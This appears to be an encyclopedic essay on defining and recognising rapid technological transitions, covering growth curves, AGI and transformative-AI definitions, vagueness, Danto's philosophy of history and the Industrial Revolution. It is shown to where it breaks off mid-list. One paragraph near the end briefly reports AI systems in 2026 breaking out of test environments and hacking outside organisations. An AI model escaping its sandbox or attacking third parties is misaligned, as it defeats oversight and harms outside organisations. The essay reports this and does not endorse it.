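# Recognising and agreeing on whether a rapid technological transition has occurred

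## What it means to say that a technological transition has occurred

A technological transition is a change in technology large enough to alter how an economy or a society works. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution. From roughly the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, Britain moved to coal, steam power and factory production, and economic growth, which had previously come in temporary spells, became self-sustaining. Historians know what followed, but contemporaries must judge a change while living through it, and they often reach different verdicts from the same events. Whether a transition has occurred became a current question for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2026, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of the founders of OpenAI, said that AI may already have reached "the singularity", according to Live Science in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the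 AI singularity* (2026).

Some of the disagreement arises because "a transition has occurred" can mean at least four things. It can mean that machines can now do something they could not do before, or that progress has become faster. It can also mean that people work, trade, fight or govern differently, or that nobody can now undo the change. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

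Capability and social change are the most likely to diverge. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) observe in *The Economics of p(doom)* that some prominent voices already consider human-level AI to be here, while its transformative effects on the economy are still to come. Both can be true, because a machine that could do a job has no effect until somebody puts it to work. Firms may first have to reorganise, and measured productivity can stagnate or even fall while they do. Social change can also happen without further technical advance. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) point out in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that governments could permanently alter policing and privacy by using existing surveillance technology widely enough.

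The speed of a transition is also separate from the shape of its growth curve. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) imagines AI research following the same path it would have followed anyway, but ten times faster. A decade of progress would then arrive every year, which could be dangerous, although the curve would have the same shape as before. Growth can also speed up for a time and then subside. Economic historians call such episodes efflorescences, and the Industrial Revolution differs from them mainly in that the growth it started did not stop.

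Permanence needs the most careful definition, since nothing outside physics is strictly irreversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use "practically irreversible" to mean that, by the time a change can be said to exist, no group could reverse it, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity qualifies, because removing it now would very probably kill an enormous number of people. So does the QWERTY keyboard, a layout from 1878 that typists still use although better ones are possible, which shows that a permanent change may not matter much. Because the definition concerns what people *could* do, the fact that a change has lasted thirty years is only weak evidence of permanence if nobody tried to reverse it.

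Claims that a transition has occurred also differ in breadth, meaning how many areas of life the change touches, and extremity, meaning how large it is for its time. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations but left most of economic life unchanged. Electricity reached almost every area of life, yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no jump in measures of human well-being comparable to the one that came with the Industrial Revolution. They distinguish narrowly transformative technology (nuclear weapons), transformative technology (electricity, the internal combustion engine) and radically transformative technology, a level that only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have reached. The number of transitions therefore depends on which level is being counted. The physicist Robert Ayres finds five technological transformations since 1770, but only one change in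 that period reaches the top level.

### Occurred, under way, or only begun

The tense of a claim about a transition matters as much as its content. "The transition has occurred" means that the change has already happened and can be examined. "The transition is under way" means that part of the change has happened and more is coming, so it includes a forecast. "This will later be seen as the start" is almost entirely a forecast, because its truth depends on events that have not happened.

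At a given date, it can be accurate to say that a transition is under way but not that it has occurred. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, notes that developments up to 1810 may already have guaranteed the Industrial Revolution's eventual effect on the world, even though most of that effect came later. If that is right, an observer in 1810 who said that the transition had occurred would have been right that the outcome was settled but wrong about living standards. An observer who said that it was under way would have been entirely right. But if British growth had faded in the 1820s, as earlier bursts of growth had, it would have been false to say in 1810 that a transformation of the world was under way, even with the same mills and steam engines in place.

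### Three kinds of growth

Claims about speed usually include a word for the shape of a curve, and people use these words loosely. Let A be the quantity of interest, such as an economy's output, and t the time in years.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, k, so every doubling takes the same time. The amount at time t is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting amount. The curve has no point at which it "takes off". The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that from any point on it, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind, so the feeling of being at a critical moment is not evidence of one.

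Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows as A(t) = A₀e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. This growth soon becomes very fast, but the quantity remains finite at every date.

Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case, the relative growth rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so dA/dt = kA² and A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t). As t approaches 1/(kA₀), the denominator approaches zero and A grows without bound.

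Suppose three economies each start with an output of 1 and a growth rate of 1% a year, with growth compounding continuously.

| Kind of growth | Output after t years | Year of first doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 1% for ever | e^(0.01t) | 69 | 139 | 208 |
| Super-exponential: the rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a year | e^(0.01t + 0.00025t²) | 36 | 57 | 73 |
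| Singular: the rate rises in proportion to output | 1/(1 − 0.01t) | 50 | 75 | 88 |

The singular economy reaches infinite output in year 100, but it trails the super-exponential one until about year 96. Anyone who ranked them by their first 50 years would have picked the wrong one as the explosive case.

Ord points out that whether growth is singular depends on how a quantity's rate of increase relates to its size at every level, however large. Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless one assumes a particular formula. Many economic models use the formula dA/dt = kAʳ, in which any r above 1 makes A reach infinity in finite time. Using it makes it easy to mistake any rising growth rate for growth towards infinity. Ord also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Modellers expect the equation to stop fitting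 before then, and the useful question is how far it fits.

### Intelligence explosion, singularity, AGI, transformative AI

Four terms dominate discussion of an AI transition, and each has its own origin.

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good had described the idea in 1959 without the name, according to the timeline of early arguments in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and Alan Turing had already suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human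 intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Even if all its premises are true, the argument shows only that a better machine would be possible, not how much better or how soon. Each round of improvement might yield less than the one before, in which case the process would fizzle out. The speed also depends on how long each round takes. Ord recounts a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research that produces the doublings. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that takes one, then half a year, and since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four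 years. This singular growth requires the rounds to become shorter without limit. If every round takes at least a month, for example, because somebody has to train a model or build a chip, then only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and growth can't become infinite by then, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. An intelligence explosion is therefore compatible with any of the fast curves above, and proving that one had occurred would not prove that there had been a mathematical singularity.

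The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann said that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, later gave the word its present association with machines in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create greater-than-human intelligence, which would drive progress much faster than people can, partly by making still more intelligent successors. Vinge called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The possible routes he described were AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology.

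Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary technological progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Later authors added other senses of the term. Growiec and Prettner use it for a state in which the world economy no longer needs human input, and Ord uses it for the vertical line on the equation's graph. These senses concern what people can predict, who does the work and the shape of a curve, and none of them entails the others. Even Ray Kurzweil, the author most closely identified with the technological singularity, thought a mathematical singularity unlikely because a finite world cannot hold infinite knowledge.

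Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that would apply to quite different machines. In 1997 Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and are usable wherever industrial or military operations would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's mission statement refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Press reports in 2024 described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits, a figure that a company could reach or miss for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The phrase "human-level" does not help much because, as *The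 Relativity of AGI* (2026) explains, people differ widely in ability, education and access to tools, and nobody has fixed which tasks count, how to weigh them, or how much time and computing power the people and the AI may each use.

"Transformative AI" was an attempt to avoid these difficulties by looking at effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky chose those two because they brought about fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilisation. The comparison leaves a lot to judgement, as Karnofsky acknowledged, so a more detailed definition accompanied it. An AI system would count if it met any of these conditions:

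- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people ultimately come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers, the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages.
- It was itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that became the main driver of such a transition.

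The condition about jobs concerns capability, so a system could meet it before any worker lost a job. Whether the condition about science has been met cannot be settled until later generations give their opinion. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

The term "transformative AI" has since changed in meaning. Karnofsky wanted it to be less restrictive than AGI, so that a system with large gaps in its abilities could qualify if its effects were big enough. Growiec and Prettner quote Karnofsky's comparison with approval, but they require machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and they set a somewhat higher bar for transformative AI than for AGI. Whether "transformative AI is here" is a stronger claim than "AGI is here" therefore depends on which definition is used.

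### Why a transition has no obvious date

People could agree on which claim, tense and measure they meant and still disagree about the date, because "transition" is vague. A vague word has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. For example, twilight is neither clearly day nor clearly night. Similarly, no one can name the day on which a child stopped being a child.

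The classic illustration is the heap paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) starts with one grain of wheat, which does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, since a single grain can hardly make the difference. Each step like this seems harmless, but repeating it leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The same reasoning works on economies. An economy growing at 1% a year has not gone through a transition, and an extra twentieth of a percentage point of growth cannot change that. After 180 such steps the economy is growing at 10% a year, and by this reasoning it has still not gone through a transition.

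Philosophers mostly agree that the argument goes wrong but disagree about where. According to the epistemic theory, one of the harmless-looking steps is false. Some particular grain completes the heap, and some particular year is the first after the transition, but nobody can find out which. The boundary depends on how all speakers use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace, so anyone who named the right year would be lucky. Even its defenders concede that the theory is hard to believe.

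The main rival is supervaluationism, which holds that usage leaves open a range of equally acceptable ways to make the word precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Oddly, this makes "There was a first year after the transition" true, because there is a first year on every way of making the word precise, but it is not true of any particular year that it was the first. On degree theories, "the transition has occurred" becomes gradually truer as the change proceeds. Defenders of these theories then need to explain why, in a given year, the claim should be true to degree 0.6 and not 0.5.

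When people disagree about a transition's date within the borderline zone, the epistemic theory holds that there is a correct answer, though nobody will ever learn it, while supervaluationism holds that there is none. Neither theory gives any reason to expect more data to produce the exact year.

Neither theory implies that there was no transition. Noon differs from midnight however long dusk lasts, and concluding that a transition did not happen because nobody can say when it happened repeats the mistake in the heap argument. The edges of the uncertain zone are also vague, just as it is no clearer when twilight begins than when day ends.

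In an invented example, three observers watch the super-exponential economy from the table, in which annual growth starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points each year. All three have the same complete and accurate statistics. Anna says the transition occurs when growth passes 2%, which happens in year 20. Boris says it occurs when output has doubled, in about year 36. Clara says it occurs when growth passes 3%, in year 40.

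| Year | Annual growth | Output (start = 1) | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.13 | no | no | no |
| 30 | 2.5% | 1.69 | yes | no | no |
| 38 | 2.9% | 2.10 | yes | yes | no |
| 45 | 3.25% | 2.60 | yes | yes | yes |

In year 30, Anna thinks the transition occurred ten years ago, while Boris and Clara think it has yet to occur. No statistic could settle their disagreement, because they already agree on all of them. By year 45 all three agree that the transition has occurred, but their dates for it span twenty years. The growth curve doesn't show which date is right, because growth rises by the same twentieth of a point every year, including years 20, 36 and 40. Growth began to speed up in year 0, long before any of them would have said that anything had happened.

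Anna and Clara look at the same quantity but draw the line in different places, which is vagueness. Boris looks at a different quantity, which is closer to ambiguity, where a word has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out that a speaker can clear up an ambiguity by saying which meaning was intended, but cannot make "child" literally mean "person under eighteen" by intending it. Such a cut-off is a stipulation, to be judged by its usefulness. Boris can end the misunderstanding with Anna by saying "I mean the level of output", but Clara can explain the choice of 3% at length and Anna may still see no reason to prefer it to 2%.

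Boris's test also has a defect that theirs do not. An economy that grew at a steady 1%, with no acceleration, would pass it in year 69.

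## Whether people living through a transition can recognise it

People who agree on a definition, a measure and a threshold may still be unable to say whether a transition is happening, because the answer depends partly on future events. The philosopher Arthur Danto analysed this difficulty in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), a book about what historians can know about events that the people living through them could not.

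### Danto and the Ideal Chronicler

Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. His best-known example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618". Nobody could have written this in 1618, because it also refers to the end of the war in 1648. Another example is "Jones was planting a prize-winning rose". A neighbour could see Jones planting a rose, but the rose became a prize-winner only at a later competition.

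More information would not have helped the neighbour. To show this, Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and instantly writes it all down. The Chronicler's record of 1618 would not include the fact that the Thirty Years War had begun, even though it would include every word and motive of the Protestant nobles who threw the emperor's officials out of a window in Prague, the event historians usually treat as the war's trigger.

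The Chronicler can record what people are trying to do. As van den Akker (2025) explains in *Knowledge and Narrative*, "Jones is planting a rose" is true even if the rose never comes up. So in the 1760s the Chronicler could have written that James Watt was trying to build a more efficient steam engine, but not that he was helping to start the Industrial Revolution.

Words such as "began", "anticipated", "gave rise to" and "classic" often refer implicitly to later events. A reader who called Danto's book an instant classic in 1965 was expressing enthusiasm. By 1985, when a new edition came out, there was evidence for the claim that had not existed twenty years earlier. "Transition" can work in the same way, since a transition leads to something, and people in the middle of one may not know what that is.

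### The argument from unknown consequences

Danto's point suggests an argument that contemporaries can never recognise a transition:

1. To call a change a transition is to describe it by its consequences.
2. Those consequences lie in the future of the people living through the change.
3. Nobody can know them yet.
4. So nobody living through the change can know that it is a transition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise holds for some claims about transitions and fails for others.

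The first premise holds for claims that a change is permanent or is the start of something. It fails for claims about what machines can do now or how people already work, because the Chronicler could record those. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes both kinds of claim, since the Chronicler could check its condition about jobs but not its condition about science.

The second premise is doubtful because transitions are not instantaneous. The Industrial Revolution took about a century, so someone living through it in 1840 could look back on sixty years of its consequences. Danto's own example shows the same thing. Nobody in 1618 could know that a long war had begun, but by 1640, while the fighting was still going on, any soldier could use a narrative sentence and say that a war of more than twenty years had begun in 1618.

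The third premise concerns whether there is anything to know yet. Danto thought that a statement about an undecided future is not yet true or false, so even a perfect forecaster could not know it. *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* follows Gottlob Frege in replying that truths are timeless. On this view, it was always true that the war that began in 1618 would last thirty years, but people had no means of finding out. Virmajoki (2025), in *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler*, objects that the thought experiment confuses an event's properties with its relations to other events. Being the start of a thirty-year war is a relation between 1618 and 1648, so a record that omits it may still completely describe what happened in 1618. These objections matter to the theory of history, but they do not help contemporaries, because neither identifies anything an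 observer in 1618 could have used to learn how long the war would last.

A better objection to Danto's argument is that people often do know things about the future, such as when the next high tide will be. They know these things by forecasting, which uses different evidence from the traces an event leaves behind. Danto remarked that footprints exist after the event that made them, not before it. But the evidence for a forecast can still be strong. Danto's argument shows that contemporaries cannot have a historian's kind of proof, but it does not establish how well they could forecast.

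In *Predicting History*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested how well people and machines could predict which US diplomatic cables historians would later consider important. The State Department exchanged nearly two million of these cables with its embassies and consulates between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy. The researchers scored how important each cable had seemed when it was sent, using markings such as its secrecy and urgency. As a rough substitute for the Ideal Chronicler, they also trained a machine-learning model on the text and markings of cables up to 1978, together with the historians' choices. They then tested how well each method identified the 168 cables from 1979 that the historians had chosen.

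| Method | Correctly picked | Wrongly picked (false alarms) | Chosen by historians but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance at the time | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Trained model | 27 | 173 | 141 |

Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct". The diplomats' markings and the model both missed most of what historians later valued, and the diplomats' markings produced more than forty false alarms for every success. The model may have done somewhat better than the table shows, because 83 of its false alarms covered the same subjects as cables the historians chose.

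The diplomats' judgement was still much better than guessing. About 2% of the cables that had seemed important in 1979 entered the official record, roughly forty times the rate of 0.05% for all cables. Their judgement was best on the largest matters. Of the ten cables from the whole period that had seemed most important, eight concerned its major events, such as the Iranian Revolution. The model did badly on a cable from a review of the policy against hiring gay people, which looked like routine administration in the 1970s but which scholars now see as part of the history of gay rights. These results are only indirect evidence about technological transitions, which are much larger than the subject of a cable. They do suggest that contemporaries will raise many false alarms, and that they are more likely to miss something that looks minor.

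The cable about gay employees was hard to spot partly because people's ideas changed. The preprint *What did Danto show?* distinguishes this difficulty from the one Danto described. Sometimes the outcome is undecided. When an animal population splits in two, nobody can tell whether a new species is starting to form, because that depends on many generations of descendants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that biologists can identify such an event only in retrospect. At other times the evidence exists but observers lack the concept they need to understand it. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in Cwm Idwal, a valley in north Wales. They walked among scored rocks, perched boulders and moraines without realising that a glacier had left them. Darwin later wrote that the signs of the glacier were at least as plain as the signs of fire in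 a burnt-down house.

The preprint describes the practical importance of all this as negligible, since everybody knows that undecided questions must wait and that ideas improve. But the two difficulties call for different responses from people trying to judge a transition. If the outcome is undecided, more study today can improve a forecast but cannot settle the question, whereas if a concept is missing, they may already have the evidence they need to answer it. People observing Britain between about 1760 and 1850 faced both difficulties.

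### Why the leading economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo published their main works in Britain between 1776 and 1817, during the Industrial Revolution. All three concluded that growth could not last. The historian E. A. Wrigley stresses in a VoxEU article that they were among the best-informed people of their time and had an excellent reason to think so.

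The classical economists held that production needed land, labour and capital. Labour and capital could increase indefinitely, but the supply of land was fixed. Almost everything people made depended on land, including food, wool, cotton, leather and timber. Metals did too, because smelting needed large amounts of charcoal, which was made from wood. To produce more, a country had to cultivate poorer land or work its existing land harder. Either way, each additional worker or pound of capital would eventually yield less, until wages and profits were low and growth stopped. Ricardo wrote that the laws of nature would make this state permanent. Malthus added that population tends to multiply while food supply can at best grow by steady additions, so extra people would absorb any gain.

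In the chapter *The classical economists* (2016), Wrigley notes that these economists knew England had advanced substantially over the previous two centuries. But they expected the advance to lose momentum, and they saw no reason why most people should be better off at the end of an expansion than at the beginning.

Economists of the time had reason to expect Britain's growth to level off, because that had happened in the Netherlands, the most similar country. Smith thought that Britain was following the Dutch, and Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, argues that he was right. In the 1670s only about 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture, a share that England had reached by 1800. By 1700 a third of the Dutch lived in towns of at least 5,000 people. The Dutch economy then stagnated for a century, and the urban share fell. The economists also had no sudden leap in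 prosperity to notice. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts later estimated that British output per head grew by about 0.35% a year between 1780 and 1801, a rate at which it takes two centuries to double.

The theory left out coal. Wrigley explains this by restating the limit on land as a limit on energy. Before coal, nearly all the energy people used came from recent plant growth, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for fires. Plants capture less than half a per cent of the solar energy that reaches them. To make iron with charcoal on the scale of the mid-nineteenth century, Britain would have had to cover its entire surface with woodland. Coal is plant material that accumulated over geological time, so burning it takes no land away from crops. For a long time it could supply only heat, but steam engines then turned heat into motion, which allowed coal to replace muscles as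 well as firewood.

According to Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, coal already supplied about half of all energy in the first decade of the eighteenth century. Its share rose to 61% in the 1750s, 79% in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 92% in the 1850s. When Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the country had already gone a long way towards escaping the limit the book described.

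Like Darwin in the Welsh valley, the economists had the evidence around them but no theoretical reason to look for it. They also had no national energy statistics, which historians have compiled only recently. But part of the answer was still undecided. In 1776 steam engines mostly pumped water, and nobody could be sure that engineers would make them good enough to drive factories, ships and trains. Even if Smith had thought in terms of energy, he would have had to guess. He was wrong about future growth, but he probably had better reasons for his view than someone correctly predicting two centuries of growth in 1776 would have had.

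The economists' mistake should worry a modern forecaster more than simple ignorance would, because they had a clear mechanism and a close historical parallel, and both led them to the wrong conclusion. Malthus published the *Essay on Population* in 1798, just as the limits it described were ceasing to apply in his own country.

### What other contemporaries noticed

Economists may have been misled by their theory, but few other people seem to have recognised the Industrial Revolution either. In *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, Riello and O'Brien (2004) found that most of the population, most of the governing elite and many writers, including Jane Austen, Wordsworth, Keats and Byron, seemed unaware that they were living through a transition to a modern world. Few surviving diaries show any concern with industrialisation.

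Geography explains much of this. Industry was concentrated in certain districts, and large parts of southern England, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland looked much as they always had. The ruling class lived mainly in the countryside and spent seasons in London and Bath. Politicians watched overseas trade figures more closely than they watched factories. People also lacked basic facts. Before the first census, in 1801, a significant minority of educated people believed the population was stagnant or falling, when it was growing.

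However, writers' silence about industry is only weak evidence that they failed to notice it. A novelist may notice a cotton mill but choose to write about marriage, and a diary is unlikely to contain a theory of economic growth. The people who did write about industry are more informative. There were more of them than the list of silent poets suggests, and they noticed different things.

New machines attracted attention first. In 1789 the journalist William Combe wrote that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, which could spin more than 4,000 threads at once from a single water wheel, had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, quotes the passage as an early sign of the idea of an industrial revolution. Combe's forecast was correct, but it concerned manufacturing, and he could have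 been right about the cotton industry even if the whole economy had stopped growing in 1820.

The same caution applies to the phrase "industrial revolution", which French writers used before British ones did. Riello and O'Brien trace it to a writer named Otto in 1799, and Komlos (2003), in *The Industrial Revolution as the Escape from the Malthusian Trap*, reports that contemporaries said that year that the revolution had begun in France. The phrase did not yet mean what it means now, and using it did not commit anyone to the view that incomes would keep rising for generations, though these contemporaries may well have seen real changes in French workshops. Nor does the late British adoption of the phrase show that the British had noticed nothing, since Combe had already described the change using only the word "revolution".

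The Luddites, textile workers who smashed machinery in the Midlands and the north of England from 1811, saw that particular machines threatened their wages and trades, which Ricardo's readers in London might have missed. They had excellent evidence for this judgement about the present and near future. It did not depend on whether the economy would keep growing, and their attacks would have made equal sense in a country about to stagnate like the Netherlands.

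Other observers saw a change in society as a whole. The poet Robert Southey wrote in 1812 that a "tremendous change" had been under way for forty years and had harmed the lowest classes most. He blamed improved machinery and called the result a "moral revolution". Soon afterwards Robert Owen, who managed cotton mills in Scotland, described a society that was breaking with its past. Both recognised a transition in how people lived while it was happening, and both were mainly concerned with the damage. Recognising the change did not settle whether it would leave people better or worse off. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay attacked Southey on this point, arguing that British labourers were "on the whole better off as to physical comforts" than those in any comparable part of the old world. Liberty Fund reprints the passage in *Lord Macaulay writes a devastating review of Southey's Colloquies*.

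Lasting growth was the hardest thing to recognise, and the wars with France made it harder. In 1814 the magistrate and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that the progress of British manufactures over the previous thirty years "exceeds all credibility". But Britain had been at war for most of that time, and many people feared that the war had created the boom artificially. The slump that followed peace in 1815 seemed to justify this fear. According to Hardy, people could look back over fifty years of industrial progress and regard it as a lasting transformation only after the economy recovered in the early 1820s. In 1822 the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find its whole face "entirely altered".

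Liverpool's remark describes a change that had already happened, and the Ideal Chronicler could have made it. Macaulay went further in his 1830 review. He imagined a Britain of 1930 with fifty million inhabitants, better fed, clothed and housed than people in 1830, and added that many would think such a prophecy insane. He reasoned that improvement had continued for a long time, so there was no good reason to expect decline. This method was cruder than Ricardo's and would have failed badly in Amsterdam in 1700, but it gave the better answer in Britain in 1830.

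Friedrich Engels, who knew Manchester well, wrote in 1845 that the history of the English working classes began in the second half of the eighteenth century, with the steam engine and the machines for working cotton, and that these inventions had led to an industrial revolution. This is what Danto calls a narrative sentence, because it describes the previous century's inventions by their later effects. Engels could write it while the transition was still in progress because enough of those effects had already appeared. Wrigley credits the generation of Engels and Karl Marx with being the first to fully appreciate that output was rising fast and would probably keep rising, though Macaulay's review suggests that some people recognised this earlier. Wrigley adds that those who agreed about growth still disagreed widely about what it would lead to.

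Some people living through the Industrial Revolution recognised the new machinery within a few years and the social upheaval within a few decades, so it is too simple to say that contemporaries failed to notice it. Confidence that the growth would last came later still, and most educated people were slower to recognise each of these things. Those who did notice had an incomplete picture, which Hardy points out relied heavily on cotton exports and famous inventions. He adds that free-traders and factory reformers each had political reasons to emphasise a sudden change. They tended to overlook the slower growth of crafts and trade in earlier centuries, which later historians have stressed.

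### Would a singularity be too spectacular to miss?

Britain's transition was slow and uneven. A much faster one might be easier to recognise, and Vernor Vinge thought the singularity would be obvious. According to the Kurzweil Library's *When the Singularity happens, it will be 'very obvious'* (2011), Vinge told an interviewer that it "would be spectacular enough that there wouldn't be any question". He suggested two signs: events that no human can explain, and people who say the singularity has happened and can demonstrably outperform you in everything you do. He also joked that if nothing had happened by 2070, believers would insist that it had happened without anyone noticing.

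Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He also said that a singularity has to "be good at everything and change everything".

Vinge and Seth disagree less than it seems, because they have different evidence in mind. Vinge's second sign is a present capability. If something outperforms the best people at every task they set it, they can discover this by testing it, without knowing the future or the shape of a curve. Seth rules out the feeling of standing at a turning point as evidence, but not a test of this kind. However, Seth also requires the singularity to change everything, which no test of a machine can establish in advance.

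Vinge's confidence depends on the change being sudden and general. In his 1993 essay, he expected the runaway to be faster than any previous technical revolution and thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers involved. If that is right, there would be little time to argue about borderline cases. If machines instead surpass people at some tasks years before others, the experience could be more like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution, when the change was overwhelming in Manchester but hard to see from Bath.

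How striking a change looks is also a poor guide to what it will lead to. The French writer Flora Tristan was terrified by a 500-horsepower steam engine that seemed to her to dwarf human abilities, and foreign visitors to Britain filled their journals with descriptions of furnaces, chimneys and railways. Yet Riello and O'Brien, who examined about ninety such accounts, judge that most offer little insight into industrialisation. The economist Michel Chevalier complained at the time that visitors described what they saw without asking what caused it.

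In 2026, AI systems broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. Elon Musk cited such incidents, along with solutions to open mathematical problems, as signs of the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, attributed the break-outs to badly configured security and said that they had nothing to do with superintelligence. By Vinge's standard, that informed people could still disagree about this was evidence that the singularity had not happened, but by Seth's, they would disagree whether or not it had.

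## How soon acceleration can be detected in the data

Anil Seth's point that the feeling of standing at a turning point is weak evidence of one can be illustrated with a simple example. Suppose some measure of technology doubles every year. In year 5 and year 50 alike, half of the total so far arrived in the past twelve months, and the coming year will add as much as all the previous years together. Observers in those two years who plot the curve on a chart scaled to the present value will see practically the same picture.

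A machine that improves at a constant rate will eventually overtake the people who do a particular job. The timing matters a great deal to them, but crossing that threshold doesn't show that progress has sped up. Showing acceleration requires evidence that the percentage growth rate has risen or, equivalently, that doubling times have shortened. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, steady exponential growth is a straight line and acceleration bends it upwards.

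### A doomsday that stayed on schedule for thirty years

The growth of the world's population once bent upwards in this way. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years, and found that the growth rate had itself been rising. Their formula was roughly

N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where N is the population and T is the number of years left until a date in late 2026. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles whenever T halves, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the resulting doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. When T reaches zero, the population is infinite. Von Foerster and colleagues gave the date as Friday 13 November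 2026.

The exact date of von Foerster's doomsday, 13 November 2026, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Even that margin assumes the formula is right and the exponent is close to 1. With an exponent of 1.17, a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. Two thousand years of data were therefore enough to show that growth had accelerated, but they only loosely fixed when the formula would reach infinity. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster did not believe in the doomsday and expected some form of control to stop the growth first.

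The forecast did well for decades. Stuart Umpleby checked it in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (*Science*, 1987). According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead of the forecast in about 1994, halfway between the original paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. It fell behind soon afterwards, and did not become infinite on 13 November 2026 as predicted.

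Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much earlier than these checks on the level. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. The formula required a rate of about 1.5% in 1960 and 3% in 1994, but the actual rate in 1994 was about half that. The population was still above the curve in 1994 because it had grown faster than the formula required in the 1960s and had not yet lost that lead. A level can therefore stay on an accelerating curve for decades after the acceleration has ended.

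### How many improvements an observer has to see

Von Foerster had two thousand years of data. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, worked out how little would be enough in the case of AI, if an observer had ideal data. They model AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies the capability of AI by the same factor. The observer knows the arrival rate at the start and has to choose between two explanations of what follows:

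- **Steady progress.** The arrival rate never changes. Capability then grows exponentially, apart from random variation.
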